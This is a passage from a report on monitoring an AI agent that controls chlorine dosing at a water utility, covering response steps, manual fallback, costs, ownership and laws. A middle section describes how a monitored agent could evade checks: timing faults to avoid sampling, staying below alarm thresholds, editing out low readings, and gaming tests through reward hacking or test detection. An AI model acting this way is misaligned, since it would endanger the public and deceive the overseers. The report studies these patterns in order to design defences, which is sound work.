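An alarm with a PPV of 15% easily justifies testing the water by hand, but probably not shutting down the agent. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when p times the harm avoided exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of acting needlessly. If a needless hand test is a thousandth as bad as an untreated fault, testing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.1%. If needlessly taking over from the agent is a quarter as bad as an untreated fault, taking over is worthwhile only when p is above 20%.

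The utility can therefore respond in steps, each of which needs stronger evidence than the last:

| Step | When to take it | What the utility does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recheck | One channel raises an alarm | An operator reads the live SCADA value and tests the outlet water by hand within 15 minutes |
| 2. Take a separate sample | The hand test confirms the alarm or leaves doubt | A technician tests water from another place with another method, and keeps a bottle for the laboratory |
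| 3. Limit the agent | Two channels point to a fault, or the doubt lasts an hour | The controller refuses any cut in the dose, a person approves increases, and the agent can no longer mark readings as faulty |
| 4. Revert to manual control | Chlorine nears the legal minimum, or the fault continues despite the limits | Operators disconnect the agent and set the dose themselves |

Most of the improvement comes from the recheck. Suppose the hand test detects 95% of real faults and wrongly indicates a fault 2% of the time. It would then confirm fewer than 0.2 of the single channel's 8.8 false alarms a year and 1.5 of its 1.6 real detections, raising the PPV from 15% to about 90%. This assumes that the hand test's errors are independent of the channel's. The BioWatch follow-up tests did not meet this assumption, so they helped less than one would expect from the number of tests.

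It also assumes that the fault is still there when the operator arrives. Cincinnati's water-quality stations automatically collected a sample whenever they raised an alert. In the simulations, health alerts for slow-acting germs often came after most of the contaminated water had left the network, and sampling found the contaminant in only 48% of those incidents. A small automatic sampler at the utility's outlet would let a technician test the water from the hour of the alarm.

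The utility can take easily reversed steps before it has proof. Cincinnati's procedures classed contamination as possible, credible or confirmed. In one simulated poisoning that began at midnight, complaints raised an alert at 06:39. Staff judged contamination possible at 07:06 and changed the network's operation seven minutes later to limit the spread. They confirmed it at 08:23 and warned the public at 09:06, but the laboratory results did not arrive until 17:19. Operators should likewise act on severe alarms before the usual checks are finished. If the outlet analyser shows no chlorine, they should take over the dosing while someone runs the hand test.

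### How long operators can run a plant by hand

The last step works only if people can still run the plant. CISA and its partners advise operators to include ways to bypass or replace an AI system in their existing safety and incident plans. Many water utilities would struggle to do this. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control screens, while the other 39% could not or were unsure.

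*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a later SANS survey of industrial organisations in which a far smaller share, only 15%, said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. The two surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, so they don't show a decline. Both also rely on what organisations say about themselves, so a utility should treat the results with some caution.

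Two days may be much too short after a cyberattack. Control Global's *What would a cyber attack mean to control system recovery*, a trade blog post from about 2016, describes a US utility that lost its SCADA system and took about four months to recover, with staff stationed at its substations. Ukraine's grid was still under manual control more than four months after it was attacked. Nitzsche's *From Compliance To Resilience* reports that ransomware forced the water treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, into manual operation in 2024. In Texas, intruders caused one town's water system to overflow before operators regained manual control.

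Losing an AI agent is usually less serious than losing SCADA. If the agent misbehaves but the control system is sound, the utility can go back to a conventional controller that holds a fixed chlorine target, which operators can adjust on their screens. The utility could probably run this way for months. It would need full manual operation only if it could no longer trust SCADA either, for example after an intrusion through the agent's account. The response plan should treat these as separate fallbacks, each with its own time limit.

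A utility running without the agent may run short of operators before it reaches the limits of its equipment. Keeping one person at the dosing controls around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A utility that cut its operating staff after installing the agent might be able to staff the controls for a weekend but not for a month. It could test this by disconnecting the agent for several days each year, with the conventional controller on standby, and recording how well the operators kept the chlorine on target.

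## How a monitored agent can adapt to its monitors

A channel that detects 80% of faults today may detect far fewer next year, even if the instruments still work perfectly, because the agent may have adapted. Adaptation here means a change in behaviour that sets off fewer alarms but leaves the fault in place. Some adaptation is deliberate, but it can also come from training and tuning without anyone intending it.

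### Adaptation without intent

Suppose the supplier tries two versions of the utility's agent for a month each and keeps the one that causes fewer alarms. Version A leaves chlorine too low in 10 hours, spread across the day, and the monitors detect eight of them. Version B leaves it too low in 30 hours, mostly at night when nobody takes samples, and the monitors detect six. The supplier keeps version B, although it leaves chlorine too low for three times as many hours. Version B caused fewer alarms because most of its faults happened to occur when nobody was sampling, even though it has no plan to avoid the technician. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the supplier chose between versions by the number of alarms, and that number then stopped being a good measure of faults.

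Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Operators can produce the same effect by manually adjusting the agent's settings until the alarms stop.

Agents that work on computer tasks already find ways to pass checks without doing the work as intended. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted to tempt them, and judges classed the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. That figure isn't a rate for ordinary work. But prompts that stressed valid methods did not reliably reduce the behaviour, so a utility shouldn't expect much from such instructions. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing computer systems, describes some agents that passed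 the checks with a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair.

The difference between deliberate and unintended adaptation matters mainly for choosing a defence. Unintended adaptation depends on the monitor's results reaching whoever trains, tunes or selects the agent, while deliberate evasion needs only knowledge of the monitor. A utility will often be unable to tell which one it is dealing with, so it should limit both that feedback and what the agent can learn about the monitor.

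Either kind can take four general forms:

| Form | What it could look like at the utility | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The dose is right on the mornings when the technician takes samples | Random checks |
| Staying below a threshold | An alarm needs five readings in a row marked as faulty, and the agent marks four | Cumulative limits |
| Improving the indicator but not the service | The pump schedule sends the freshest water to the district with the sampled taps | Withheld indicators and rotated sensors |
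| Corrupting the channel | The agent replaces low readings with estimates | No write access, and physical watermarking |

The best measurements of these behaviours come from people and firms under inspection.

### US air pollution on unmonitored days

US counties have to keep airborne particles below national limits. Measuring the particles takes a filter, a field visit and a laboratory, so the EPA allows many sites to measure on only one day in six. It publishes each year's schedule in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine particle levels on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles block, whether or not the ground monitor is running.

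Between 2001 and 2013, the air around 1,193 sites was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Pollution was level for five days and dipped on the sixth, when it was monitored. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when that level had been far below the limit.

Zou's comparisons strongly suggest that the monitoring schedule caused the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site shut down, its gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. Local governments seem to have played a part. They were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to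 drive less and save energy, on a monitored day, but this explains only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which usually have spare capacity and can move production from one day to another.

The 1.6% figure doesn't transfer to a water plant, because it depends on how easily the polluters could change their output for a day. A coal power plant that runs around the clock can hardly do that. An AI agent can change a chlorine dose within minutes, so its gap could be much larger. The conditions that produced the gap still apply there, though. An agent wouldn't need to see the sampling schedule to adapt to it. If the technician always samples on Tuesdays, and the supplier rewards the agent for good samples and low chlorine use, training will favour versions that happen to dose more on Tuesdays.

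### Volkswagen and the road tests

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during an official test. In normal driving, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

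The regulators' routine tests missed this for years. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to find out whether diesel cars could be clean on real roads. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on set routes in California, and took one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The project's award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

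The road test measured the same pollutant as the official test, but under conditions the software treated as ordinary driving. Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States now test emissions on real roads as well, according to the ICCT. Some diesel cars certified to strict standards still emit two to four times the limit.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed this behaviour, so the case is a poor guide to how often an AI agent would behave this way, but a better guide to which checks would fail. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that current language models do well above chance at telling tests from real use. It is less clear whether they act on this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested, and another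 in which recognising a test and acting on it were separate abilities.

Good results on a simulated plant are therefore weaker evidence than good results at the real plant during normal operation. The utility should also remove cues that reveal a check to the agent. For example, the technician's visit may appear in a maintenance calendar that the agent reads, or a sampling pump may slightly change the flow a few minutes before each sample.

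### What happened when China automated its monitors

China's air monitors are the closest parallel to the utility's historian. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central government, which judged local officials partly by the results. Nobody validated the data, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Earlier researchers had found suspicious irregularities at an index value of 100, a critical threshold.

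From 2012 onwards, cities connected their air pollution monitors to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed high, while satellite readings showed no jump. The PM10 instruments had not changed, so the difference came from what happened to the readings after they were taken.

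Greenstone and colleagues give the increase as 35% of the post-switch average of 99.5, so the earlier reports must have averaged around 65, about two-thirds of the true level. Part of the rise may come from a stricter rule on missing data, which required 20 hours of readings for a daily figure instead of 12, though that rule also removed one way of cheating. Underreporting wasn't universal, as 33 of the 74 cities with their own estimates showed a statistically significant jump.

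The utility could repeat this test when it removes the agent's account on the historian. Suppose the stored outlet readings averaged 0.80 mg/L in the month before and 0.72 in the month after, while tap samples stayed the same. The agent had probably been editing out low readings, since the water itself doesn't seem to have changed. The test applies to both officials and agents because it doesn't depend on motive. Chinese officials wanted promotion, while an agent might have picked up the habit in training, but in both cases the recorded data would shift abruptly when the editing stopped.

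Officials in China kept manipulating pollution readings after monitoring was automated. Some had water sprayed near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the probability of a city giving other contracts to the firm that ran its monitors then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell, but the satellite readings didn't. By a rough estimate, these dealings undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities involved.

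An AI agent cannot award contracts, but its supplier might do business with the laboratory that tests the water. Each repair moved the problem to the next weakest point in the channel, so a utility that has fixed its data historian should still check the historian's records against a source outside the agent's reach a few years later.

An agent can also avoid detection by switching a monitor off at the right time. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether shutdowns at more than 1,300 US monitors coincided with days for which local governments had forecast bad air. They found clusters of monitors that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The utility could run the same check on the hours that its agent marks as faulty. If a tenth of all hours are rainy but half of the marks fall in those hours, the agent may be hiding the hours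 when chlorine is hardest to control. But mud also causes real analyser faults in storms, so the fair comparison is with the marks that human operators made in earlier storms.

### Random checks

The simplest defence against an agent that times its actions to avoid checks is to make the checks unpredictable. Suppose the utility checks the water on one day in six, and the agent leaves chlorine too low on 10 days. If the agent knows the schedule, all 10 days may fall between checks, and the utility catches none. If each day has an independent one-in-six chance of a check, the chance of missing all 10 is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, so the utility has an 84% chance of catching at least one.

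| Share of days checked at random | 1 bad day | 5 bad days | 10 bad days | 20 bad days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 12 | 8% | 35% | 58% | 82% |
| One in six | 17% | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| One in three | 33% | 87% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are good at finding repeated behavior but poor at finding a single event. They work for detecting chlorine that is kept slightly too low, which causes harm over weeks. They don't protect against a single disastrous overdose, which the controller has to block.

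The 84% figure also depends on a check always detecting a fault that happens that day. If a check detects only 80% of such faults, the figure falls to 76%. Short faults lower it much more. If chlorine is low for only two hours of each bad day, a single hand test at a random hour has a one-in-12 chance of catching the fault, and the chance of catching a fault on at least one of the 10 bad days falls to 13%. A portable recorder that runs all day would restore the figure to 84%.

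How the utility picks the days for checks also matters. If it picks one day at random from each block of six to keep the technician's workload even, the agent can predict that no more checks will come in that block once one has taken place. This leaves an average of 2.5 predictable days out of six. Rolling a die every morning avoids this, but some fortnights will then have no check, and managers have to resist the urge to even things out.

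Random checks work on a trained agent by removing the pattern that training could pick up, whereas they work on a factory owner through fear of being caught. If a low dose is as likely to reduce the agent's reward on Wednesday as on Tuesday, training has no basis for favouring versions that treat the two days differently.

Zou considers a random calendar for air monitors but notes that short notice is hard on staff who have to visit sites and run laboratory tests, and that a calendar drawn up in advance might leak to local polluters. Short notice should be much easier for a utility with one plant and a technician on site, which could also check more often. At sites that measured every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although some of those sites showed signs of gaming.

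### Withheld indicators and rotated sensors

Training can only favour behaviour that affects the agent's score. The utility can therefore let the supplier train and tune the agent on some indicators and withhold others to test it. For example, the supplier might receive the outlet readings but never the weight of the chlorine store or the tap results. If a new version raises the share of hours on target at the outlet from 95% to 99% but the tap samples don't improve, it may have improved only the readings, not the water.

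A withheld indicator becomes less reliable the more often it is used. Suppose a faulty version of the agent has a 10% chance of passing the withheld check by luck. If the supplier submits 20 faulty versions and learns only whether each one passed, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The utility should therefore count the rejected versions and use a previously unused indicator to confirm any version that passes after many failures. When the utility finds a shortcut, it should close the shortcut and test again, because a version that switches to another shortcut has not been repaired. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise recommends that reports of reward hacking state how many runs the testers made and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

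Rotating sensors applies the same idea to places. Suppose the town has 12 points where a portable chlorine recorder fits, and chlorine is too low at three of them. A recorder fixed at one of the other nine will never detect the fault. If the technician moves it to a random point each week, it has a 25% chance of detecting the fault each week and a 90% chance within eight weeks. Each point needs its own baseline, though, because chlorine is normally lower at the far ends of the network. The utility should keep at least one sensor in a fixed place to track trends.

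### Cumulative limits

An agent can deviate without triggering a fixed-threshold alarm by staying just below the threshold. The cumulative-sum chart described earlier is harder to evade than a simple limit, but it ignores shortfalls smaller than its allowance of 0.025 mg/L. An agent that held every reading at 0.78 instead of 0.80 mg/L would never move the chart's running total above zero.

A cumulative limit closes this gap by adding up every deviation over a long period, with no allowance. A shortfall of 0.02 mg/L in each of 720 hours adds up to 14.4 over a month. If hourly readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the monthly sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √720, or about 1.3. A limit of 4 would therefore cause few false alarms, and the agent would cross it after 200 hours. Real readings are correlated from one hour to the next, so the utility should base the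 limit on the spread of past monthly sums, which will be wider. The utility also has to rule out a small analyser error, which would add up in the same way.

The same method works for counts. If an alarm sounds when the agent marks five readings in a row as faulty, the agent can avoid it by marking four at a time. A monthly cap of, say, 20 marks catches this.

An agent can also adapt to a cumulative limit by staying just under it. But if the monthly limit is 4, the agent can lower chlorine by an average of less than 0.006 mg/L, which harms nobody. The utility should base such limits on how much damage an agent could do if it used the whole allowance every month.

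### Physical watermarking

The defences so far assume that at least some readings are real. Physical watermarking can detect replayed readings like those in the Stuxnet attack. The controller adds small, random, secret variations to its commands, and software checks whether their effects appear in the readings. Replayed readings lack these effects because they were recorded before the controller added the variations.

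Suppose the utility's controller adds 0.05 mg/L to the dose or subtracts 0.05 mg/L each hour, at random and with equal probability. The agent sets the dose but cannot see these changes. Suppose also that chlorine at the outlet changes by the same amount within the hour, and that other causes make the readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L. The software takes each reading's difference from the average, reverses its sign if the controller subtracted that hour, and averages the results over 36 hours. Genuine readings should give about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05/√36, or 0.008. Replayed readings should give about zero. With a cutoff halfway between, at 0.025, a working sensor fails the test about 0.1% of the time and a replay passes about 2% of the time.

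The test can also detect other faults. The wrongly scaled controller would show an effect of about 0.10 instead of 0.05, so the software should look for effects that are too large as well as too small. If the agent fills gaps in the record with a constant 0.80, those hours show no effect, and the software can test them separately.

But a sensor that always reads 0.30 mg/L too high would pass, because its readings still rise and fall with the coin tosses. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, deal with this by using two tests. In their simplest model, the next reading y depends on the current one, on the command u plus the secret variation e, and on random noise w:

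yₜ₊₁ = a × yₜ + b × (uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ

The first test checks that the reported readings move with e as strongly as b predicts. The second subtracts everything the model can explain, including the effect of e, and checks that the remainder is no larger than ordinary noise. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a dishonest sensor which keeps passing both tests can add only distortion whose average power is zero, so in the long run it cannot make the system perform worse than its readings suggest. In one of their examples without a watermark, a sensor invents all its readings, and the output has 9.5 times its normal variance while the reports look perfect.

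The proof holds over unlimited time for an idealised system whose behaviour the defender knows exactly. At the utility, the chlorine left by a given dose changes with the river, so a constant error of 0.30 could be mistaken for the effect of cleaner water, and hand tests are still necessary.

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tried watermarking on a scaled-down water network with six consumer tanks. In earlier experiments on the same network, an intruder who replayed all the relevant readings could hide water theft completely. As a watermark, they randomly varied how far each tank's inlet valve opened, between 25% and 45%, and compared the spread of the flow readings with the spread this should produce. With 250 readings at a time, they detected every replay at five tanks but only 71% at the sixth. With 10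 readings, detection ranged from 53% to 88%.

The paper tests replayed readings from before the watermark was in use, and leaves for later work the case of an intruder who records and replays watermarked readings. Its test checks only the spread of the readings, which such a recording might reproduce. Checking the readings against the actual sequence of secret variations, as in the coin-toss example, is safer.

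Watermarking deliberately makes control slightly worse. In the example, the standard deviation of outlet chlorine rises from 0.05 to about 0.07 mg/L. Unless the software subtracts the known variations first, the utility would have to widen its ordinary alarm limits, moving the lower one from 0.65 to about 0.59 mg/L. Halving the variations disturbs control less, but the test then needs about four times as many readings, which takes six days instead of a day and a half. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem and gives a procedure for solving it even when the defender does not know the system's parameters in advance.

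Ahmed and colleagues note that frequent changes use more energy and wear out valves, though they consider this minor for modern equipment. The method doesn't suit equipment that is only on or off, which rules out many pumps. They ran it for only a few weeks, on a test network. For a small utility, removing the agent's write access and testing the water by hand will probably do more good for less money. Watermarking makes more sense where an intruder could reach the sensors and a false reading would be dangerous within hours.

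A watermark shows only that the readings respond to the dose, so if the agent doses too little and the analyser reports the resulting level correctly, the readings still pass the watermark check.

### Secrecy and accountability

Most of these defences keep something secret, which makes the monitoring harder for others to check. If nobody outside the utility knows what it measures, managers can ignore a bad result or drop an indicator that embarrasses them. A supplier cannot show that an indicator it has never seen is faulty. Staff also need to know about the watermark, because an operator who doesn't may see chlorine rise and fall every hour, take it for a fault and override the controller.

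Satchidanandan and Kumar's method offers a good compromise, because everyone in the system may know how the controller generates its random variations and only the actual values are secret. The utility could likewise publish what it measures, how often on average, and what happens after an alarm, and hide only the dates, the places and the coin tosses. Withheld indicators are harder to handle this way, because a supplier that knows about the chlorine scale can tune for it. The utility could tell the supplier that such indicators exist but show the details and results only to the regulator.

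Most of the secrets also need to be kept only for a limited time. If each day's draw is independent, the utility can publish a sampling date and its result afterwards without helping the agent predict future dates. To prove that it didn't pick the dates afterwards, the utility could have the outside laboratory draw up the year's random schedule, add a long random number and publish a hash of the two in January. The laboratory would tell the technician each morning whether to sample. At the end of the year it would release the schedule and the number, and anyone could check them against the hash. Until then, the schedule has to stay off any system that the agent can read, including the shared calendar.

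Secrecy matters less when an indicator is hard to satisfy without providing the service. The US sites that measured the air every day were publicly known, and Zou found no gap at them. A continuous chlorine recorder at the far end of the network, outside the agent's control, could be just as public, because the agent could keep its readings up only by keeping chlorine in the water there at all hours.

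## Costs, ownership and duties to report

An AI agent would find it hard to falsify the readings of a public chlorine recorder at the far end of the water network, but the utility has to pay for the recorder every year, whether or not it detects a problem. Someone also has to own the recorder, check its readings and decide whom to tell about a bad result.

### What one channel costs

Suppose the utility wants a second chlorine analyser at the outlet with its own recorder, regular laboratory tests of tap water, and a technician who spends half the week on both. Best practice for monitoring deployed AI is still nascent, according to NIST (2026), so the prices here are assumptions:

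| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $40,000 installed, spread over eight years | $5,000 |
| Calibration and chemicals | Supplies and spare parts | $4,000 |
| Sampling | 100 laboratory tests at $60 | $6,000 |
| Staff | Half of a technician who costs $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Privacy and security | One outside review | $5,000 |
| Total to run the channel | | $60,000 |
| False alarms | Nine at $5,000 each | $45,000 |

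Equipment makes up a twelfth of the running cost and staff two-thirds. A utility could avoid most of the cost by buying the analyser without paying anyone to calibrate and read it, but it would lose most of the benefit. The figure of nine false alarms a year is close to what a single hourly channel produced in the earlier example. The $5,000 for each false alarm covers overtime, urgent laboratory tests and about a day on the conventional controller.

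Monitoring the agent's own records costs money too. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) lists storage for every model call and tool use, computing power for automated checks, and staff to review alerts. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's output for policy violations, once added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and an expensive one only on whatever looked risky. Doing a hand test only after an alarm saves money in the same way.

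Independent observation channels can also reveal personal information. A tap sample comes with an address and a time when somebody was home. A voltage sensor in a house records when the power there goes off, and a count of stomach illness in a street of 40 people may identify the patient. The utility can store the district instead of the address and delete names once it has investigated a complaint. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding, when the log format is designed, what gets logged, who can see it and how long it is kept. This is much easier than removing personal data later.

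A new channel can also give an intruder a way in. A recorder with both a mobile connection and a cable to the plant network links the internet to the dosing controls. The simplest defence is to give the recorder its own display and never connect it to the plant network. If an outside auditor needs plant data, the plant can send it out through a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction.

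### What three large programmes cost

KFF Health News reported in 2025 that the US National Wastewater Surveillance System cost about $125 million a year and that the government had proposed cutting this to about $25 million. The system covered roughly 40% of the population, or about 135 million people, so it cost about 93 cents per person a year. At that rate, a town of 50,000 would pay about $46,000 a year. The average is a poor guide for small towns, because a laboratory test costs about the same whether the sewage comes from 5,000 people or 500,000.

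BioWatch, the air-sampling programme, has cost roughly $80 million a year, or about $130,000 for each of its 600 collectors. Over 12 years that adds up to nearly $1 billion, more than $6 million for each of its 149 alarms. Cost per alarm is a slightly unfair measure, since BioWatch is meant to protect against an attack that may never come, but GAO's findings left doubt about whether it would detect one. A planned automated version had an estimated lifetime cost of $5.8 billion before the government cancelled it in 2014.

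Power companies have installed phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current on the grid many times a second. The US Department of Energy's *Factors Affecting PMU Installation Costs* (2014) found that companies in its grant programme paid an average of $40,000 to $180,000 to buy, install and commission each unit. The device was a small part of this cost, and communications links, security requirements and skilled labour made up much of the rest. Recorders that researchers plug into ordinary outlets avoid most of those costs because nobody has to work inside a substation, but they can't monitor a particular transmission line.

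### A break-even case

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a hidden fault that would cost $20 million, and the channel would avert half of the expected loss. It is worth buying if:

chance of a fault × loss × share averted > running cost + cost of false alarms

The left side is 0.02 × $20 million × 0.5 = $200,000. The right side is $60,000 + $45,000 = $105,000, so the utility's net gain is $95,000 a year.

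Averting half of the loss is harder than detecting half of the faults, because some damage occurs before anyone responds. If the channel detects 80% of faults, but on average three-eighths of the damage has already happened by the time someone responds, it averts 0.8 × 5/8, or 50%, of the loss.

Most of these inputs are guesses, so it helps to know how far each could change, with the others fixed, before the channel stopped being worthwhile:

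| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a hidden fault | 2% | 1.05% |
| Loss from a fault | $20 million | $10.5 million |
| Share of the loss averted | 50% | 26% |
| False alarms a year | 9 | 28 |
| Running cost | $60,000 | $155,000 |

The chance of a fault is the least certain input. The formula for rare disasters implies that one plant would have to run for 150 years without a hidden fault before its owner could be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below 2%. But managers only have to judge whether the rate is above or below about 1%.

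False alarms are the easiest cost to reduce. Suppose an operator responds to each alarm with a hand test that costs $100 and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. Nine tests a year cost $900, and wrongly confirmed alarms add about $900 more. The hand test also misses 5% of real faults, which lowers the benefit to $190,000. The utility's net gain is then about $128,000 a year instead of $95,000.

### A utility for 5,000 people

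For a smaller utility, the channel would cost more than it saves. If the loss is proportional to population, a fault in a town of 5,000 costs $2 million, and averting half of the expected loss is worth only $20,000 a year. The analyser, the technician and the false alarms still cost $105,000, so the channel would lose $85,000 a year.

If the loss is $400 per person, the channel is worth $4 per person a year and breaks even at about 26,000 people, or about 16,000 with the hand test.

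The small utility could buy less monitoring. For perhaps $5,000 a year, its operator could weigh the chlorine store every week and an outside laboratory could test one tap sample a week. These checks would miss short faults and find others late, but if they averted 30% of the expected loss, they would be worth $12,000. The $7,000 difference would cover one false alarm a year.

Ten small utilities could also share a technician, a laboratory contract and the software. If sharing cut the running cost to $15,000 each, the full channel with hand tests would cost each utility $16,800 a year and be worth $19,000. Without the hand tests, sharing wouldn't help, because false alarms would still cost each plant $45,000.

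Small towns can suffer large losses. In *The Economic Costs of the Walkerton Water Crisis*, Livernois estimated that the outbreak in Walkerton, a town of about 5,000 people, cost at least C$64.5 million. If a loss that size had a 2% chance of occurring each year, averting half of it would be worth about C$645,000 a year, several times the cost of the full channel. Most hidden faults would do much less damage than Walkerton's, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

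Much of the Walkerton loss also fell on residents and the province, not on the utility. A utility that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to buy too little monitoring, even if its managers calculate everything correctly. This is a good reason for someone else to pay for part of the observation channel, or for the law to require the channel.

### Who should own the channel

Four kinds of organisation could own a channel that checks the agent:

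| Owner | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows the plant and can act within minutes | May explain away results that look bad for its managers | Outlet analyser, chlorine scale, hand tests |
| AI vendor | Knows the agent and can compare many plants | Judges its own product, and may train the agent on the results | Transcripts, comparisons between sites |
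| Regulator | Can demand data and publish it | Visits rarely and responds slowly | Surprise tests, withheld indicators |
| Third party | Has no stake in the chlorine dose | Depends on whoever hires and pays it | Tap samples |

The operator should own the channels that give fast warnings, because nobody else can take over the dosing in time. The vendor is the only owner likely to notice a small fault shared by 25 plants, but it would then have to report a defect in something it sells. This conflict of interest makes its results a weak substitute for those of the other owners, though still a useful addition.

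The work can be divided among several organisations. For example, the utility could own the sample bottles, the laboratory could test the water, and the regulator could receive the results at the same time as the utility. Neither recipient could then withhold a bad month's results without the other knowing, as India withheld its death registrations.

A third party seems the obvious choice for the slower checks, but its independence depends heavily on how it is paid. Researchers in India tested this in an unusually good experiment.

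### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the trial made four changes:

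- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The existing system was hardly working. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney emissions, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Across the pollutants in the trial, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed that a factory was within the limit.

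Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Duflo and colleagues also found an improvement when they compared the same auditor's work under the two systems. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly, and did so when it no longer cost them business.

The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The average effect was modest, but it came from changing the rules for auditors, not the pollution limits. It presumably also depended on factories expecting the regulator to act on an honest report.

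Most of the changes were made together, so the trial cannshow how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. Still, the result should apply fairly well to monitoring AI agents, because it concerns the checkers' incentives rather than what they check.

A water regulator could follow the same design. Every utility would pay into a fund in proportion to its size. The regulator would pick a laboratory at random from an approved list, pay it a fixed fee, and have a second laboratory retest one sample in five. At $60 a test, retesting 20 of the example utility's 100 samples would cost $1,200 a year. This is a small addition to the cost of a $60,000 channel, and it helps keep the other results reliable.

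### Laws and deadlines

Current laws mostly deal with either the developer of an AI model or the operator of the infrastructure:

| Rule | Who it covers | Starting date | Main duty | Requires outcome data from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, including those in water and power | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 | Monitor after sale, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | No, but allows it |
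| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay | No |
| US grid standard CIP-015-1 | Operators of larger grid systems | October 1, 2028 for control centres, October 1, 2030 for other covered sites | Monitor internal network traffic | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 1, 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, but the public can report incidents |
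| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Hire an outside auditor every year | No |

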